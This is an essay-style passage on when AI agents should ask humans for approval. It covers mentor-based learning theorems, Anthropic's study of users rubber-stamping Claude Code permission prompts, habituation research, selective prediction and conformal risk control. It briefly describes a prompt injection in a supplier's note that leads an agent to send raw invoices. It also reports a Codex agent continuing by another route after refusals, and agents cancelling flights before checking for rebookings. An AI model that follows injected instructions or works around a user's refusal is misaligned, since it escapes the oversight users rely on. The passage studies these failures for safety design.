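The best reply to this argument is that the agent can choose what to learn instead of relying on whatever is in the log. When it meets an unfamiliar request, it can ask about that one without waiting for 50 similar ones to accumulate. Asking may prevent harm now, and the answer gives the agent an example for later. The cost rule includes only the first benefit, so it undervalues questions asked early. Asking is also safer than Wei's method of allowing some risky actions to see what happens.

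Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied when this is enough to avoid catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable harm. In their model, an agent faces T situations one after another. In each, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Write mₜ for the probability that the action in situation t avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The chance of getting through all of them is the product:

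overall safety = m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T

Small risks add up quickly. If each action is 99.9% safe, the agent has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 actions without an unsafe one.

The agent never observes these probabilities, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. Plaut and colleagues measure the agent's performance by its regret, which is the mentor's overall safety minus the agent's. They want the regret to approach zero as T grows, along with the share of situations in which the agent asks for help.

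They also assume that the agent can transfer what it learns between similar situations. If it copies what the mentor would do in a similar situation, the loss of safety is at most proportional to the distance between the two situations. Without some such assumption, the agent would learn nothing about the next message from an answer about the last one.

### Why an agent may have to keep asking

Their first result is that if the share of situations in which the agent asks falls to zero, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case. This means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though its mentor would certainly have avoided one.

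The proof constructs an environment too varied for the agent's questions to cover. Suppose the agent will face a million situations, spread evenly along a line with 10,000 sections. Each section has two actions, one perfectly safe and one slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section reveals nothing about the others. The wrong action carries a 0.005% risk in the middle of a section, and this risk falls to zero at the edges.

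An agent that asks 1,000 questions can learn about at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000, so it chooses wrongly in about 450,000 situations. Each mistake carries an average risk of catastrophe of only 0.0025%, but together they reduce the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe to about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000. Asking once in each section would have prevented these mistakes. However, if an agent asks ever more rarely, the proof can always divide the line into more sections than the agent has questions.

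This is a worst case, in which the safe choice follows no pattern from one section to the next. Most users are more predictable. Someone who refuses to give her address to one stranger will probably refuse to give it to others.

### When the questions can become rarer

The second result covers mentors whose behaviour is learnable, meaning that the agent knows a set of policies that includes the mentor's and the set is simple enough. One measure of the set's complexity is its VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which its policies can produce every combination of answers. The VC dimension is one for policies of the form "approve payments below some limit", because no limit would approve the larger of two payments and refuse the smaller.

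Plaut and colleagues proved that if this number is finite, and the environment can't pick exact situations to trip up the agent, an algorithm can make both the regret and the rate of asking approach zero. (A stricter measure of complexity, the Littlestone dimension, makes the condition on the environment unnecessary.) The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and repeats these steps:

1. With a small probability, ask the mentor regardless of the situation, and reduce the weight of each candidate policy that would have acted differently.
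2. Otherwise, pick a candidate at random, favouring those with more weight, and see which action it recommends.
3. Look for a similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that same action. If the closest one is too far away, ask the mentor.
4. If it is close enough, take the action.

The random questions limit how often the agent makes mistakes, and the check for similarity limits how much harm each mistake can do.

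The algorithm works without information about how harmful any action is. Its guarantee is therefore useful even though an approval log doesn't record harm, provided that the mentor takes harm into account. But the guarantee is only that the agent will be almost as safe as the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor will be careless too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI for an application that has no mentor who is almost always safe.

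An assistant must also be useful, which this model leaves out. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds rewards and lets the agent's actions change which situations it meets later, sometimes permanently. In one example, the agent has two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. An agent that learns only by experiment can't find out which is which until it is too late.

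They proved that, under conditions much like those of the earlier result, an agent with a mentor earns an average reward that approaches the mentor's, while it asks questions less and less often. The proof shows that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the earlier model also does well in this one, because it ends up in much the same situations as the mentor would have.

However, the questions become rarer only slowly. The upper bound on their number grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of situations the agent faces and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe one. If we ignore constant factors, the bound for an agent that faces a million situations is 3% of them when n is 1, 10% when n is 2, and 81% when n is 32, the number of features in the MIT calendar agent. A real agent might need far fewer questions, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

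### Pessimistic agents

Earlier work obtained similar guarantees with Bayesian methods, in which an agent starts with a set of hypotheses and updates their probabilities as evidence comes in. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with hypotheses about how the world works. It considers the most probable ones, enough to cover, say, 95% of its belief, and chooses the plan that does best if the worst of them is true. It hands the decision to its mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every plan could be worthless.

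Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event, though its mentor may be. The designers don't have to specify which events they fear. For each event that has never happened, the agent's hypotheses include a world that is exactly like the real one until the event happens and gives no reward afterwards. Because the event has never happened, past experience can't rule out that world, so the agent avoids the event.

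By contrast, a danger that is missing from an approval log has no effect on a model trained on that log. But the theorem about the pessimistic agent doesn't rule out an event happening again once it has happened, and computing the agent's plans is feasible only when the set of hypotheses is very simple.

The later imitator by Cohen and colleagues has a set of hypotheses about how the person it copies would act. It takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives that action. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks with the remaining probability. Suppose one hypothesis gives a 90% chance that Robb would withhold his address, and another gives only 10%. The minimum is 10% for withholding it and 10% for sending it, so the imitator asks 80% of the time. If the second hypothesis gave 85% for withholding it instead, the minimums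 would be 85% and 10%, and the imitator would ask only 5% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues proved that the imitator's questions become rarer and that, with high probability, events that would be extremely unlikely under the person's control remain unlikely under the imitator's. They also ran a small simulation in which the imitator chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. In each of 20 runs, about 12,300 of the 32,768 time steps called for a recommendation. The imitator asked an average of about 487 questions per run, equal to 4% of the recommendations, and no client left in any run.

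The simulation included the person's true policy among its roughly half a million hypotheses, as the theorems require. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, because no computer model matches a real person exactly. The questions may also never stop. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes the pessimistic imitator's principle as "Don't do anything I might never do", and says that following it may always require some human oversight.

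### Recognising an unfamiliar case

The most doubtful assumption in the work by Plaut and colleagues is that the agent can measure how similar two situations are. In their example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray seem almost identical, but if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a sensible measure would have to place them far apart. A message that contains an address presents the same difficulty, as it did for the MIT confidence formula.

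In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to reach a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the far right. They then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere, with an expert program available to help. Without help, the agent tended to run past the coin to the right-hand wall.

Asking for help when it was unsure which move to make improved the agent's results, but it mostly asked at the wall, after it had already missed the coin. Asking when a detector flagged an unusual scene worked better. However, for the same number of questions, asking at random moments worked about as well as using the best detector, and clearly better than asking when the agent was unsure.

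An asking policy that Trinh and colleagues trained directly on the new levels timed its requests much better. It asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. They suspect that the original agent had no internal representation of the coin, because it could win every training level by running to the right. Something similar could happen with an approval log. If the presence of an address never affected a user's past answers, training does little to make the model track it, and the model will treat the first message in which it matters like all the others.

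An agent that asks too late gains little when its actions are irreversible. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, agents doing software engineering recovered 76% of the time whether or not they noticed their first mistake. On tasks that involved operating a computer, they recovered 18% of the time when they noticed it and 16% when they didn't.

A larger comparison, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), tested 23 ways of deciding when to hand control to an expert, in 19 simulated environments. None was consistently the best, and their results fell far short of the best possible policy. This problem was harder than the one in the theorems, because the agents couldn't consult the expert during training and met unfamiliar tasks in the test. But an assistant faces a similar problem when a company trains it in advance and then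 releases it to users with different lives.

The theorems therefore support imitation only for an agent that can recognise unfamiliar cases and has a reliable mentor to ask about them. They don't cover a model that a company trains on an old log and then leaves to decide alone. Plaut and colleagues point out that an old log can still save the agent some questions, because it doesn't have to ask about situations the log covers. Robb's earlier answers could have taught Muse that it could send "yes, still available" without asking. Muse would still have had to ask about the first message with his address in it, and Robb would have had to read the question.

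## Approvals given out of habit

The guarantees for agents that ask for help assume a mentor who thinks about each situation before answering. People who use coding agents may get hundreds of permission prompts a day, and they approve many without reading them. A model trained on those answers learns how people respond to prompts, which can be very different from what they would want if they read them.

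The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In manual mode, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks the user before running a command. Users approve 97% of these prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks.

Many users also turn off the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. An approval log from such a session would contain no answers to learn from, even though the agent kept acting.

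### One dangerous command

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous, a user who reads everything and refuses only those 10 will approve 99.9%. A test of whether users notice dangerous requests has to include some.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

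Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a language model reviews actions in the user's place. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 that it let through, so adding their refusals to auto mode's would have raised the catch rate to only 89.6%.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action that caused it. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

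This comparison covers real work, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so if the safety system flagged harmless sessions more often in auto mode, auto mode would look safer than it was.

### What a model learns from inattentive answers

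If a company trains a model on answers like the testers' and the model predicts every one correctly, an agent that follows it will let through 86.4% of dangerous commands, because the testers approved that share.

A realistic imitator would do worse because it can't predict exactly when a user will be paying attention. Its best estimate for a dangerous command may be a 14% chance that the user refuses. With the usual 50% threshold, it would predict approval every time and catch none of the dangerous commands.

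The refusals in the log are also misleading. Suppose users receive 10,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous, and refuse 3% of all requests and 13.6% of the dangerous ones. They will refuse 300 requests, of which 1.36 on average are dangerous, or about one in 220. The other refusals concern harmless actions that the user didn't want, such as a slow test or an unnecessary software package, so a model that learns to predict refusals will mostly learn the user's taste.

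Refusals still provide some evidence of danger. In this example, 0.45% of refused requests are dangerous, compared with 0.09% of approved ones. A company can reduce the effect of individual lapses of attention by comparing refusal rates across many users. If 1,000 users received the same dangerous command, about 136 would refuse it, while only about 30 would refuse a typical harmless one, a difference that is easy to detect. But some harmless commands will annoy 14% of users into refusing them too, and the refusal rate alone can't distinguish these commands from dangerous ones. A company could use the rate to choose which commands to send to a security specialist, who would then have to judge the danger.

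Inattention also changes when asking is worthwhile. The earlier calculation assumed that each harm was as bad as 5,000 interruptions, and that a model could pick out 1,000 suspicious requests containing 9 of the 10 dangerous ones. With the catch rates from Anthropic's study, the losses in interruptions are:

| Policy | Perfect reviewer | 17% (early in a session) | 13.6% (average) | 5% (after 50 prompts) |
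|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Ask about the suspicious requests | 6,000 | 43,350 | 44,880 | 48,750 |
| Always ask | 10,000 | 51,500 | 53,200 | 57,500 |

Always asking is now worse than never asking, because the user answers 10,000 questions and prevents only 1.36 harms. The risk needed to justify a question rises from 0.02% to about 0.15% (1/(0.136 × 5,000)), which is above the average risk of 0.1%. Asking about the suspicious requests is still worthwhile, but it prevents far less harm than before. Always asking would again be better than never asking if each harm were as bad as more than about 7,350 interruptions.

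A perfect imitator does better than any policy in the 13.6% column. If the agent asks only about the 300 requests that the user would refuse, the loss is 300 + 8.64 × 5,000 = 43,500. That is exactly as safe as always asking, with 3% of the interruptions. This is a point in favour of imitation, because when people approve out of habit, a model that answers for them removes very little protection. But the model still lets through most of the harm, as the user already did. A reviewer that caught 89% of the dangers without taking up the user's time would reduce the loss to 5,500, plus the loss from any harmless actions it blocked.

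### Why people stop reading

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. People habituate quickly to security warnings. In one experiment described in *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures.

In *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), students installed and ranked Android apps on their own phones for three weeks. The researchers first told them to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos, and quizzed them to make sure they knew which four. The students followed this instruction much less often as the weeks went by, yet at the end they rated their concern about those permissions at about 6 out of 7.

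Users may not read a dangerous request carefully, even if they have never seen one like it. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) reports three experiments on how habituation spreads. People who had learned to ignore everyday notifications also paid less attention to new security warnings that looked similar. A coding agent's permission prompts usually look alike, with the same box and buttons whether the agent is asking to list a folder or erase it.

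People who work with agents also describe approving requests out of habit. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another said that with three hours left to deliver something, he wouldn't read anything.

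Salerno and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't treat repeated approval by itself as evidence that a user wants the same decision in future, because the approval may come from habit, fatigue or a deadline. They apply this specifically to systems that use past decisions to predict or adjust permissions.

Their interviews show that refusals can be ambiguous too. One practitioner refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. He couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits he had tried to set. A user who refuses to let an agent read a password file may object to that one command or to anything that requires the password, and a log of commands and answers doesn't show which.

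In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests. These self-reports probably overstate how careful people are. Anthropic's testers were different people, but their answers to a clearly dangerous command suggest that such care often fails in practice.

Reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to help much either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, including reading secret files and running destructive commands. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely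 to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long the developers had used agents.

This may explain why users reject so many plans and so few commands, since a plan determines what they will get and a command is a step towards it. But users may reject a plan only because they want something done differently. The 39% figure suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't show whether they would notice a danger in one.

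Even users who read a prompt carefully may not be able to tell what harm an action could do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had allowed actions to run without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the script to run. Approving such a prompt doesn't necessarily show that the user would accept the harm.

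### How far to trust the figures

The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The survey evidence is mixed. About 31% of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. But in Wu and colleagues' survey, developers of safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than other respondents did, for six of the seven kinds of action.

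The case against imitation holds even if real users are twice as attentive as the testers and catch 27% of dangerous commands. Always asking would then cost about 46,400 in the example, less than never asking, but a perfect imitator of those users would still let through almost three-quarters of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he notes that it still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks hidden in web pages and files. The independent surveys support the finding that people approve without looking, but they don't measure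 a catch rate, so only Anthropic's study supports the 13.6% figure.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether about one person in seven is reliably careful or everyone is careful about one time in seven. A model trained on a careful person's own log could learn good habits, while one trained on pooled answers would learn the average. The fall from 17% to 5% suggests that attention fades, which would affect careful people too, but it doesn't rule out large differences between people.

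Users may also be right to approve so much. Reading a prompt takes effort, and most prompts are harmless. Suppose that reading one properly takes as much effort as dealing with one interruption, and a user believes that one request in 100,000 will do harm as bad as 5,000 interruptions. Reading then saves her only 0.05 interruptions per prompt on average, so she is better off not reading. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found something like this attitude in interviews with 17 experienced developers, who settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight. This may be a reasonable way to work, but it makes the approvals useless as labels for dangerous requests, because a model can't learn from an unread approval whether the user would have accepted the action if she had read the prompt.

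Earned trust is hard to separate from habit in real work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the reviewers' approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.

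Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality, so they can't rule out that the agents improved. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up by Yu, Liu and Zhang on the same data, found that the comments people wrote stayed about as varied, specific and constructive as before. This is some evidence against a general decline in care, although reviewers who stop reading may leave no comment. Both studies concern finished code, which people approve far less readily than permission prompts.

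### Getting better answers

If inattention and uninformative prompts make the labels bad, better prompts might fix them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested this with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions in total. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a normal prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

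Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt. Half of the requests were malicious.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The action, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

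The last version stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and linked that statement to the steps that proved it. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts in any form. Organising them around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference from the full log was a 7.9-percentage-point reduction, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. For violations that depended on several steps, both versions led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

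A slower prompt can still be worth the extra time. In the 10,000-request example, using the short description to ask about the 1,000 suspicious requests would catch 45% of the harmful ones among them and leave a total loss of 30,750. The consequence prompt takes about twice as long, so each question counts as two interruptions. But it would catch 75.8%, reducing the total loss to about 17,900, not counting the extra harmless requests that users would refuse.

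Those catch rates would probably be lower in everyday use. Even with the short description, the volunteers caught 45% of unsafe requests, and Yan's participants who decided on every action refused about 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%. The studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that bad requests were common in the first two, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw only one among many harmless prompts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* warns that habituation becomes the main risk when violations are rare, and recommends varying their frequency in future studies.

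Designers can also make important prompts stand out. In Vance and colleagues' experiment, students whose warnings kept changing in appearance remained much more careful over the three weeks than those who always saw the same design. *The Fog of Warnings* found that a distinct look, or a different way of responding, reduced the habituation that spreads from ordinary notifications. This approach works for permissions only if the agent can already identify which requests deserve the special prompt, because users would get used to a prompt that appeared with every request.

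Another approach is to ask for approval less often. A sandbox limits which files and connections an agent can reach, so that actions inside it can run without approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), Turan simulated a reviewer who is fully reliable for 25 reviews and then tires. When this reviewer was sent every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer was sent 64% of actions. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and the best number of actions to send depends on how fast real people do.

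A developer who wants to train on approvals could also borrow Anthropic's test. The agent would occasionally show a fake dangerous request that does nothing if approved, and record whether the user refuses it. Results from many users would give an estimate of the catch rate for the cost rule. The developer could also exclude sessions in which the user approved the fake request, since the other answers in those sessions may be just as careless. At the rate Anthropic found, this would remove about 86% of sessions.

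## Letting the model abstain when it is unsure

Even a model trained on careful answers will be unsure about some requests, and it could ask when its confidence is low. The MIT calendar agents did this with their confidence formula. The approach is appealing because it doesn't require a list of dangers or an estimate of how bad each one is. But it protects users from costly cases only if the model tends to be unsure about them.

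### Coverage and selective risk

Selective prediction is prediction by a model that may abstain and leave a case to someone else. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, describe such a model as a pair of functions. One predicts an answer for each case x. The other, g(x), equals 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 if it abstains. Usually g compares a confidence score with a threshold, and the most popular score for neural networks is the highest probability that the network gives to any answer. Two quantities describe the result:

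coverage = average of g(x)

selective risk = average of (loss × g(x)) ÷ coverage

Coverage is the share of cases the model decides itself, and selective risk is its average loss on those cases. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, selective risk is the error rate on those cases.

A higher threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk too. A developer can minimize risk at a fixed coverage or maximize coverage at a fixed risk. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) contrasts both options with methods in the tradition of Chow's rule, which start from stated costs of mistakes and rejections.

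The difference matters when costs are unequal. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 requests, and going ahead would be a mistake for 40 of them. One of the 40 gives a home address to a stranger, which is as bad as 5,000 interruptions. Each of the other 39 is as bad as two. The assistant is over 99% sure about 500 requests, and the address is its only mistake among them. It would make 6 mistakes on the 300 requests it is 95–99% sure about, 18 on the 150 it is 80–95% sure about, and 15 on the remaining 50. If users always answer correctly, raising the threshold gives these results:

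| Coverage | Mistakes | Selective risk (error rate) | Average harm per action taken | Total loss, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 4.0% | 5.1 | 5,078 |
| 95% | 25 | 2.6% | 5.3 | 5,098 |
| 80% | 7 | 0.9% | 6.3 | 5,212 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2% | 10.0 | 5,500 |
| 0% | 0 | – | – | 1,000 |

Abstaining on half the requests makes the error rate twenty times lower but increases the total loss. The assistant asks 500 questions to avoid minor mistakes that together do as much harm as 78 interruptions, and it still sends the address. Its confidence roughly matches its accuracy in every band, but this one confident mistake does more harm than all the others combined. The error rate doesn't reflect that because it counts every mistake equally.

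### Where the rare cases fall

Abstention works much better if the rare cases are among those the model is least sure about. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, a rule to ask when confidence fell below 95% never triggered. If the developer instead sets coverage at 90%, the model asks about the 1,000 requests it is least sure about, which include 9 of the 10 harmful ones and only about 10% of the harmless ones.

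In this example the model abstains disproportionately on the rare class, because it has learned something about danger but has too few examples to be certain. Pugnana and colleagues say a test of abstaining models should check for this imbalance, among other things. It could be a fault in a model that scores loan applications, but a permission agent needs it. Pugnana and colleagues also compared 18 methods on 44 datasets. None was clearly best and most didn't differ significantly, so a developer whose model ranks dangerous requests badly probably can't fix that by switching to another confidence score.

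Models can also be confidently wrong about rare cases. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues trained models on five sets of photos, X-rays and text. Each set contained a misleading pattern that held for most examples but failed for some groups. One task was to detect fluid around the lung from a chest X-ray. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may still need a diagnosis.

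Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained much less. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, answering only half the cases instead of all of them raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. On a set of celebrity photos, the worst group's accuracy fell. Jones and colleagues compared the models with a hypothetical one that made the same number of right and wrong predictions but spread them across groups at random. The real models did worse than this one on the worst group.

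To explain the pattern, they give each prediction a margin equal to the model's confidence, positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. The model abstains when the margin is close to zero. They prove that, for a common type of symmetric margin distribution, abstaining more often raises accuracy on the remaining predictions if accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it if accuracy starts below 50%.

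As an invented example, suppose the margins of an agent's model follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1.5 for common requests and −0.5 for rare ones. The model abstains when its confidence is below 1.

| | Common requests | Rare requests |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if the model decides everything | 93% | 31% |
| Share on which it abstains | 30% | 62% |
| Accuracy on those it still decides | 99% | 18% |
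| Confident mistakes, as a share of all such requests | 0.6% | 31% |

The model still makes a confident mistake on almost a third of rare requests, even though it abstains on them twice as often as on common ones. If 1% of requests are rare, overall accuracy nevertheless rises from 93% to 99%.

Abstaining has still helped here by reducing mistakes on rare requests from 69% to 31%. The accuracy figure of 18% doesn't show this because it excludes the requests on which the model now asks. Raising an agent's threshold never increases the number of mistakes it makes, so the finding about worst groups is a reason to distrust the average rather than to abstain less.

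Whether the model is less certain about rare dangerous requests depends mainly on what it has learned. It will tend to be less certain about them if its features correlate even weakly with danger. But a dangerous request, such as a message containing an address, can look like a common harmless one in every feature the model uses, and the model will then be as confident about it as about the harmless ones.

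Privacy protection can make this worse. In *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know*, Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2023) studied differential privacy, which limits how much any single person's record can influence a model during training. They generated 1,000 points of one class and a single outlier of another. Ordinary training classified the outlier correctly. With privacy protection, the model got it wrong, and the stronger the protection, the more confident it was in the wrong answer. A company that pools many users' approval logs has good reason to use such protection, but it would limit how much the model learns from a single refusal of an unusual request.

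Jones and colleagues largely fixed the problem by training models to minimise loss on the worst-performing group. Abstention then improved accuracy for every group. But the developer has to label the groups during training, so someone must already know which kinds of request are being neglected. Lenders and colleagues' classifier checks for signs of discrimination as well as confidence, and can reject a prediction that fails this check even when confidence is high. An agent could check for addresses or payments in the same way.

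### Guarantees about harm

Some recent methods are meant to guarantee that harm stays below a limit. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents one for agents that operate a phone by tapping and typing. Before each step, a model called the Guardian scores the risk of the proposed action. If the score is below a threshold, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, a second model decides whether to ask the user, think again or stop.

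The threshold comes from conformal risk control, a statistical technique that uses a set of labelled examples to limit the expected loss on new ones. The user chooses a harm budget, α. The method then tries the threshold on n actions that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and picks the highest threshold for which

(harmful actions let through + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next action is harmful. With 999 labelled actions and a budget of 1%, the threshold may let through at most nine harmful ones. The guarantee holds even if the Guardian's scores are poor, because poor scores lead to a lower threshold and more questions. It requires new actions to resemble the labelled ones, though the method tries to correct for known differences, such as a different mix of apps.

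However, the formula counts every harmful action as 1, however severe it is. A 1% budget permits an average loss per action equal to 0.02 interruptions if each harm is as bad as two interruptions, and 50 if each is as bad as 5,000. *Revelation Control* (2026) proves that a limit on how often harm happens can't limit its average severity when severity has no upper bound. A developer therefore has to control severity separately.

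*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) extends this kind of guarantee to losses that vary in size. Each loss must lie between 0 and 1, so the worst possible harm counts as 1 and lesser harms as fractions of it. The method uses labelled examples to compute a number e for each new case, such that e × loss averages at most 1. If the model acts only when e is at least 1/α, then α × e is at least 1 whenever it acts. Its loss in those cases is therefore at most α × e × loss, which averages at most α.

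They distinguish two guarantees that a developer might confuse. One limits the average loss over all cases, including those on which the model abstains, and the other limits the average loss over only the cases the model decides. If an agent receives 10,000 requests, acts on 100 and does as much total harm as 1,000 interruptions, the average loss is 0.1 per request but 10 per action. The formula from Feng and colleagues gives only the first, weaker guarantee because it divides by all proposed actions, although they describe it as a limit on the harmful share of the actions the agent carries out. An agent that carries out half of its proposed actions could meet a 1% limit even if 2% of the actions it carried out were harmful.

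Guaranteeing a limit on average harm also takes a lot of data when the worst possible harm is severe. Suppose the worst harm is as bad as 5,000 interruptions, and the user will accept an average harm of one interruption per request, so the budget is 1/5,000 of the worst harm. By the formula above, even a threshold that lets through no harm needs at least 4,999 labelled actions, and a harm ten times worse would require about ten times as many. The labels must also state how much harm each action did or would have done, which an approval log doesn't record.

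CORA's test results were mixed. On MobileRisk, a public collection of phone tasks, it caught 76% of unsafe cases, while a general-purpose model acting as a critic caught 29%. But CORA also flagged 54% of safe cases, compared with the critic's 10%. The critic's overall accuracy was therefore higher, at 87% to CORA's 61%, even though it missed most of the unsafe cases. On the researchers' own 150 harmful tasks, CORA was far better at judging when to intervene, but its harm rate was 4.4%, slightly higher than the 3.6% for AutoGLM, a phone agent running without a safeguard. On 150 ordinary tasks, CORA intervened needlessly only 0.4% of the time.

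### What language-model agents do

Most language-model agents judge for themselves when to stop, with no statistical guarantee. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do this on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In each pair, one task was safe to complete and the other had a single change that meant the agent should refuse or ask. The change might be a missing detail, conflicting evidence, high stakes or a failed tool. An agent passed a pair only if it got both tasks right, so always acting or always refusing would score zero, and choosing at random could score at most 25%.

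The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and 13 models passed fewer than half. Skill at abstaining was largely independent of skill at completing tasks. More capable models have since come out, but this finding is a reason not to assume that they abstain better.

Some agents recognised the problem only after causing it. When told to cancel a flight and rebook a later one, they cancelled first, then found no suitable seat and reported that they couldn't go on. Because they expressed doubt, a log of their messages might make them look careful, but the user had already lost the flight. They could have avoided this by checking for seats before cancelling, without asking the user anything.

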